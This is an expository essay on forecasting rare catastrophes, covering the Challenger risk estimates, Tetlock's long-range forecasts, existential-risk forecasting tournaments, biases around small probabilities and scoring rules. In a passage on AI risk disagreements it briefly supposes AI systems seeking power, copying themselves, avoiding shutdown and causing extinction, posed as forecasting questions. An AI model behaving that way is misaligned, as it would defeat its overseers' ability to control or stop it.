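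Ord and colleagues offer no general method for estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is the weak point of their approach. Many mistakes are harmless, and an error in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. A relevant base rate, where one exists, is a natural choice, since it is what one would have believed without the argument. For the shuttle's two boosters, the National Research Council gives a long-run failure rate of 1 in 25. Even a 1% chance that the managers' reasoning was flawed would then raise their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,400. A 25% chance would raise it to 1 in 100, the engineers' figure.

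A second, independent argument helps more than further work on the first. In arguing that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, physicists said that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge and so have detectable effects on the Earth, and that even neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars. All three arguments would have to fail for the black holes to be dangerous.

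For new machines, past experience can help set the size of the correction. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, by Cross and Vesely, notes that new rockets fail much more often on early flights than risk models predict, because the models describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues compared the risks that engineers had overlooked with those they had recognized. The overlooked risks were about as large as the recognized ones for the American Delta rocket, which used proven parts, twice as large for Atlas, four times for the shuttle, and nine times for the early Soviet Soyuz family. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of this size to the calculated risk of a new system, and dropping it after about 125 flights if the risk has levelled off. Most of their data comes from spaceflight, so the multiples may not apply to other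 industries.

### When to depart from the base rate

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how strong the evidence must be to justify moving away from a base rate. Moving from the boosters' failure rate of 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,200. The managers cited the presence of a crew, careful procedures and 24 flights, but this evidence would be almost as probable if the risk were far higher. Raising the estimate to 13% for a freezing morning takes a ratio of about 3.6, and the engineers had the four coldest flights, all with damaged rings, and a test in which cold rubber did not spring back. The engineers were the ones asked for proof, although their claim required much weaker evidence.

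*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviewed research on expert judgments of accident risk and concluded that experts plausibly deserve extra weight only where they understand a local causal mechanism well. An engineer's opinion about what cold does to a rubber seal meets that condition, but the same engineer's opinion about the total risk of a shuttle flight deserves much less extra weight, because that risk depends on hundreds of mechanisms, including some that no one has thought of.

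A departure from the base rate is best justified when someone has tested the mechanism separately from the record of disasters, as Thiokol did with its metal plates, and when it is clear how the case differs from those in the count. One additional cause of failure is enough to raise a risk above the base rate, but lowering it a thousandfold requires that nearly every cause of past failures is absent and that no new one has replaced them.

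## Where groups of experts disagreed and how their forecasts fared

If experts deserve extra weight only where they understand a mechanism well, their forecasts should beat other people's on some subjects but not others. Testing this on rare events is slow because the forecasts have to cover years or decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022.

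### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared specialists with highly educated generalists. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants in both years estimated the probability that each of 21 countries, including Pakistan, Iran, Brazil and Sweden, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in 1997 also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as a change to the Russia-Ukraine border. The 1988 specialists were the four participants who said that much of their career had involved nuclear weapons. In 1997, specialists had to have written about the subject, and eleven qualified on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

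The researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly. A well-informed person in 1997 might have known which countries were closest to having a nuclear bomb, but could not have known who would be the American president in 2022.

India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists of candidates, so the three countries make up five of the 42 cases (12%). Nine of the 40 borders (23%) changed. The table gives Brier scores, on which a perfect forecaster would get 0 and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25.

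| Subject and period | Specialists | Generalists | Always forecasting no change | Always forecasting the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
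| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The last column is a hard benchmark because it uses the frequencies with which these events later occurred, which nobody knew in advance. Both groups still beat it on borders, where specialists and generalists did equally well. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better than the generalists over 10 and 25 years. Over five years, when almost nothing happened, anyone who forecast no change did as well as the specialists.

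For the countries that did get the bomb, the specialists' average 25-year forecast was 72%, and the generalists' was 52%. For the other countries, the averages were 9% and 13%. Each of these differences accounts for about half of the specialists' advantage over 25 years, so about half of it rests on the three countries that got the bomb. Tetlock and colleagues report that an advantage this large would almost never arise by chance. But their test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, even though Pakistan alone supplies six of them, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

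Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did not exaggerate the dangers they study, although they had expected this because those dangers make the specialists' work important. Among forecasts above 50%, 23% of the nuclear specialists' were false alarms (15 of 66), compared with 45% of the generalists' (37 of 83). The specialists did not miss more events either. Among forecasts below 50%, the event happened in 2% of the specialists' cases and 4% of the generalists'. On borders, the false-alarm rates were 24% for specialists and 27% for generalists, and both groups' forecasts were on average a few points too low.

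Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the nuclear specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built one too, it would have been slightly smaller. A nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But 25 years without nuclear use were only 1.09 times as probable under the specialists' forecast as under the others', so the outcome is hardly evidence that the specialists judged the risk better. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave nearly the same figure, 40% and 42%.

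The researchers acknowledge that their study had weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and people spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer either zero or 10%. Of all the answers, 65% were zero. The questions were also chosen to give forecasters a fair chance, in what Tetlock and colleagues call a "placid period of history". Sceptics of long-range forecasting can fairly say that the same method might fail on harder questions.

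They have a weaker case when they attribute the nuclear result to easy questions, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb, because the specialists also beat the generalists on the three countries that did proliferate. In 1997 one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could match most of this skill by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, and whether reassurance or pressure could make it stop. They think specialists had less to offer on borders because the engineering of a bomb rests on well-defined principles and the causes of secession do not. That fits Rae and Alexander's condition for trusting experts, though two subjects are too few to confirm it.

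### The gap over human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group to which Tetlock belongs, compared a larger number of experts with superforecasters, people selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half of them experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and tried to persuade one another for prize money.

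The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI rows come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The nuclear row combines Hadshar's figure for superforecasters with an expert figure from the discussion under the announcement.

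| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters over a four-month tournament that paid participants for persuasive arguments. At the end, the experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

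Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the announcement, one recalled that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the earlier reasoning was forgotten. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the teams had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions.

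A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ruled out most of these explanations. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

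### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the two groups did on them. Both underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
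| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four was about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of 65 in the experts' favour. But the results were not independent, since faster progress in AI generally would make all of them more likely. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. The experts did better on either reading, but the results still surprised them.

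Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI.

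Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

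Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

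This result counts less against forecasters than it seems to, because it covers less than three years. In Tetlock's study, the no-change rule also matched the nuclear specialists over five years, then fell well behind them. The rule also can't show where a rare event is more likely, which is the reason to forecast one, because it gives the same answer for Pakistan as for Sweden. Its good score comes from the countries that didn't change.

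So far, short-run accuracy in the tournament has not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust, although that was one hope for it. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views of the risks to 2100. Accuracy had close to zero correlation with forecasts of every long-run risk. This is perhaps unsurprising, since someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well without any special insight into whether a nuclear war would leave survivors.

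### The AI record to late 2026

Forecasts about AI have provided far more feedback than those on the other subjects, because so many of them came due quickly. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round of April and May 2026, in which one question concerned the "time horizons" that the evaluation group METR measures. A time horizon of three hours at 80% success means that an AI system completes four in five software tasks that would take a human expert three hours.

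When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to these year-end forecasts.

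The panel's longer-range forecasts are more cautious. Panellists estimated the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. This standard is much more demanding than a software benchmark, so forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks are not necessarily underestimating it here. But they have underestimated progress often enough that the possibility deserves some weight.

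In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, who had argued the year before that such AI might well arrive by 2030, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers had underestimated it by less. The table gives some of the comparisons.

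| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
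| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months mostly took six to eighteen months. Todd also says *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, came close, because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now.

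Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also read exponentially rising test scores on a linear scale, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects made the same mistake with their number series.

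The table makes the forecasters look worse than they deserve, because Todd chose which forecasts to score and because one burst of progress caused most of the misses, as with the Olympiad and the benchmarks. The five rows are therefore not five independent failures. But forecasts made in 2022 on the 38 tournament questions, which Todd did not choose, erred in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress both before and after the 2024 speed-up.

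Superforecasters seem to have changed their views on AI progress. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did, but in the 2026 survey they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 they also raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040, on a ten-point scale for ranking technologies, by about twice as much as the experts did. Four months of argument during the tournament had not changed the superforecasters' minds, but a year of results did. The comparison with experts is loose because the experts on the panel are not the ones from the tournament.

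### Why the groups disagreed

Five explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

One possible explanation is that the experts and superforecasters counted different past cases. If so, they should disagree mainly on questions with no historical record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports roughly this pattern. Both groups gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. For great natural plagues, history suggests about a 20% chance by 2100, and after allowing for modern medicine the experts estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%. The groups disagreed most about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

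Forecasters also used different reference classes. McCluskey found that many superforecasters compared recent AI progress to earlier AI hype, which had ended in disappointment. Others compared it to technologies such as the internet that had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts had promised. In the follow-up study, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are outside views based on real cases, but they support opposite conclusions.

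The choice of reference class cannot explain the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' estimate for extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by nuclear war was seven times as high, although the two risks have very different histories. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. If they had chosen a reference class separately for each risk, there would be no reason for their estimates to be high every time.

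Another explanation is that the sides disagreed about whether to trust the trend in AI. If so, most of the gap between their forecasts should disappear when everyone assumes the same progress. A survey of participants after the tournament makes it possible to test this. Hadshar reports the median estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
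|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.225% |
| AI that can fully replace human labour exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| AI raises world output by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 3% | 1% |

The experts' estimate is nine times the superforecasters' with no assumption, six times under the first assumption and three times under the second. Trust in trends therefore explains some of the gap, perhaps half of it under the second assumption, although only about twenty experts answered. It seems to explain less in the follow-up study. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, but the worried group's estimated probability of disaster was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

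This limits what the AI record of the past two years can settle. Going by the median answers in the table, a superforecaster who is now certain that AI will be able to replace human labour by 2070 should raise their estimate of extinction risk from about 0.2% to 1%. That is a large change, but the new estimate is still below the experts' original one. The change would be larger if early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to make such systems safe.

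What remains is mostly a disagreement about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute lists what divided the two sides in the follow-up:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very capable AI;
- how well society would respond.

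Different evidence would change each side's mind, as expected if they have different models of causes. Both sides proposed questions that would be settled by 2030 and said how much each answer would change their views. The worried group cared most about progress in keeping AI systems under control. The sceptics cared about lethal new technologies and about seeing an AI seek power, and they put little weight on arguments with many steps. The best question anyone found was whether an evaluator would catch an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

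The sides also agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Some of this agreement arises because these forecasts cover a broader set of harms than the forecasts for 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the world in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about how fast things will happen, and the evidence since 2022 bears on at least part of that.

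This explanation fits the data best, but it partly restates the question, because it leaves open why intelligent people who had read the same arguments still held different models. One possible reason is how people came to be in each group. According to a passage from the tournament report quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction. People who already think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it and to spend months discussing it. The follow-up's worried group came through referrals from that movement and from the study's funder, so its 25% can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

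Selection explains why estimates were high across all risks, but the choice of reference class does not. It could also help explain a difference between two sets of forecasts about nuclear war. In 1997, Tetlock's specialists thought nuclear use in the next 25 years less likely than the generalists did, whereas the tournament's experts put the probability of extinction by nuclear war seven times as high as the superforecasters did. The questions were different, but if experts tended to overstate the risks in their own subject, both groups should have given higher estimates than their comparison group. Only the tournament's experts did, which could reflect a difference in who was recruited.

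Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-range questions, many of them about unlikely events, and people who expect little to change do well on such questions. We should therefore expect superforecasters to beat enthusiasts when a technology stalls and lose to them when it takes off. The forecasts on hydrogen, carbon capture and AI all fit this pattern. Tetlock and colleagues also worry that the best forecasters in their own study may be well adapted to ordinary times but more vulnerable to sudden change.

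The last explanation is that people had little to lose by being wrong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the risk of embarrassment was far enough in the future. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That overestimate is evidence of distorted judgment, or at least of spending time mostly with people who agree. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is weaker evidence, because people with different causal models can honestly agree about next year and disagree about the next century.

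Better incentives for forecasting extinction would be hard to design, because nobody can collect a prize for having predicted it and survival would be almost no evidence of who was right. If humanity is still here in 2100, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as probable on the superforecasters' figure for AI as on the experts'. The organisers therefore paid people for predicting one another's forecasts of the distant future. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, and the five best experts put extinction by AI at 0.24%, against 3% for the experts as a whole. Their figure may not be more reliable, though, because this method can reward knowledge of one's colleagues as much as knowledge of the world. The superforecasters did better on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often talked to one another. The two groups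 were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

The next large set of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view of the pace of AI by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to one.

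## Stating small probabilities and checking them

The experts in the persuasion tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. These answers are less than three percentage points apart, but for the same harm, the expected loss is about eight times as large at 3% as at 0.38%. The way people turn a belief into a number therefore matters a great deal near zero. A person who writes 1% on a form may mean one in a hundred, or may only mean "very unlikely".

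### Remote events, ignored or inflated

People give a very unlikely event too little weight, or none, until someone asks about it, and then they give it too much. Psychologists have known about this pattern since the 1970s. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls it a Heisenberg effect, because asking the question changes the belief it was supposed to measure.

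Much of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to the choices of 25 graduate students. For gains, the weight that a probability p carries in a choice is

p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

On this curve a 1% chance counts as much as 5.5% should, and a 0.1% chance as much as 1.4%. The curve measures how much weight people give a chance when they decide, which is not the same as how likely they believe the event is. Someone can know that a lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning and still pay too much for it. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that such curves are unreliable near zero, where people sometimes exaggerate an unlikely event and sometimes ignore it.

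Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learned the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read the odds. Others learned them by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, and seeing the results. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, as if the big loss worried them, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons.

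The button-pressers typically stopped after about 15 presses, or seven or eight for each option. A 10% event has a 48% chance of never turning up in seven tries, so many of them had not seen the big loss. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They confirmed that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description of them, and found that small samples were the largest cause. But some difference remained when people had seen practically every outcome in its right proportion, so missing the rare event doesn't explain all of it. A doctor who has given a vaccine for years without seeing its rare side effect, and a parent who has just read about it, may still weigh the same odds differently.

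### How the question changes the answer

Listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. The tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". People attributed 7.8% of failures to that last branch. Another group saw the tree without three of the named branches, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should have raised the share for "all other problems" to about 47%, but put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. An engineer who leaves a cause out of a fault tree is therefore unlikely to make up for it by raising the estimate for "all other problems" enough.

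Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect with causes of death in 1994. People asked for the share of American deaths from unnatural causes said 32% on average. Others estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%. For natural causes, the single estimate was 58% and the separate estimates added up to 73%, while the true share was about 92%. Listing the causes separately raised the total in both cases, which made it more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones. So a higher estimate after a long list of scenarios is weak evidence that the first estimate was too low.

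People also misjudge how small chances accumulate over time. Maya Bar-Hillel showed in 1973 that most people would sooner bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that is half red than on drawing at least one in seven tries from a bag that is a tenth red. The second bet wins slightly more often, 52% of the time, by the same compounding formula that turns yearly risks into risks per century. In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that a car trip has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. They told others that 50 years of driving carries about a 1 in 100 chance of death and a 1 in 3 chance of a disabling injury. About 10% of the first group expected to wear seat belts, compared with 39% of the second. Because people can respond so differently to the same risk, it is best stated over the period that the decision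 covers.

The largest known effect of wording comes from a public survey that accompanied the persuasion tournament. The survey's report is quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known chances, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the medians given as percentages.

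The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The examples clearly mattered. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that when the institute later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have had no idea how large the risk was, or they may only have meant that it was very low.

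If the yearly risk of extinction stayed constant, a 5% chance by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last about 1,500 more years, and a 1 in 15 million chance would mean more than a billion. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so the odds answer is far too low even if natural hazards are the only danger. The percentage answer can be right only if the present is much more dangerous than the past, as people who worry about AI and engineered viruses believe.

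An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the wording had less effect on the tournament's own participants. The experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are used to moving between percentages and odds. This is plausible, but even if asking for odds lowered the experts' answers only a hundredfold, their 3% would become 0.03%.

### Calibration and discrimination

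Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and events she gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 small companies will go bankrupt this year, nine of them among 100 that an analyst can identify as weak and one among the other 900. The table compares four sets of forecasts. The ranking column gives the chance that a company that failed had a higher forecast than one that survived, counting ties as half. The last two columns give average penalties, which the next part explains.

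| Forecasts | Calibrated | Ranking | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every company | yes | 50% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0% for every company | no | 50% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 9% for the weak 100, 0.11% for the rest | yes | 90% | 0.0092 | 0.038 |
| 50% for the weak 100, 1% for the rest | no | 90% | 0.0261 | 0.083 |

If 1% of companies fail, someone who gives every company a 1% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender decide which ones to avoid. The forecasts in the last row are far too high, but they would help the lender. For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that judging people by calibration alone can penalize useful forecasting. Counting right and wrong answers is worse, since someone who says that no company will fail is right 99% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust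 Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as events become rarer, this count comes to depend only on the cases where nothing happened.

A forecaster can be poorly calibrated and still rank events reasonably well by likelihood. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), an AI model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was worse than if it had said 50% every time. Yet when a conjecture it solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the solved one had the higher estimate 71% of the time, so its estimates were a reasonable guide to which problems to try first.

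### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scoring rules, which means forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

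If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says f, the average Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². A forecaster who says q gets q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other gives the average price of being wrong:

(f − q)²

For the logarithmic score, the same subtraction gives

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

If the true probability is 1% and the forecaster says 0.01%, a hundred times too low, the Brier penalty is 0.0099², or about 0.0001. The logarithmic penalty is 0.036, which is 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046, minus 0.010 for the 99% of cases in which the event doesn't happen and the lower forecast scores better.

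Under the Brier score, saying 0.01% when the true probability of a disaster is 1% adds about 0.0001 to the expected penalty, about the same as saying 51% when the true probability of heads in a coin toss is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the error about the disaster adds about 180 times as much as the error about the coin toss. The reverse mistake, saying 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, adds about 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.0095 under the logarithmic score.

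This is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scores for rare disasters. But a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, found that five of 157 forecasters in the tournament gave extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, as did ten of 161 for extinction by nuclear war. Some of them may have been rounding.

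Some scholars want to penalize underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, because missing a catastrophe is worse than fearing one that never comes. Karger and colleagues answer that this would reward exaggeration and destroy trust in the forecasts. They would keep the scoring neutral and let policymakers add caution when they decide what to do. That seems right, since policymakers can't correct for exaggeration without knowing how large it is.

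### How many forecasts a check needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each, but the true chance is 3%. The chance that none happens is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 14.7%. So there is a 19.5% chance that at most one happens, in which case the forecaster appears to have been right despite being wrong by a factor of three.

If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, the usual 5% test rejects that forecast only if four or more occur. If the true probability is 3%, that happens 35% of the time. A checker needs about 300 events for an 80% chance of catching this error, and about 3,000 if the forecast is 0.1% and the truth is 0.3%. Larger errors take fewer events to detect, and about 30 are enough to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 10%.

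Overestimates are harder to detect than underestimates. Even if the events are impossible, the rule of three implies that it takes about 300 forecasts of 1% to show, at 95% confidence, that 1% is too high. This matters because people tend to overestimate the probability of a remote event when they have just been asked about it.

The better scoring rule still needs a large sample. If each of 100 events has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who said 0.01% scores better under both rules than someone who said 1%. Karger told 80,000 Hours that for still rarer events, the checker will probably never learn anything. If each event in a set has a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, whether the forecaster said 1% or one in a million.

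These sample sizes also assume that the events are independent. If the 100 events came in ten groups of ten that always happen together, such as the defaults of ten banks in one crisis, a 3% risk would produce no occurrences 74% of the time.

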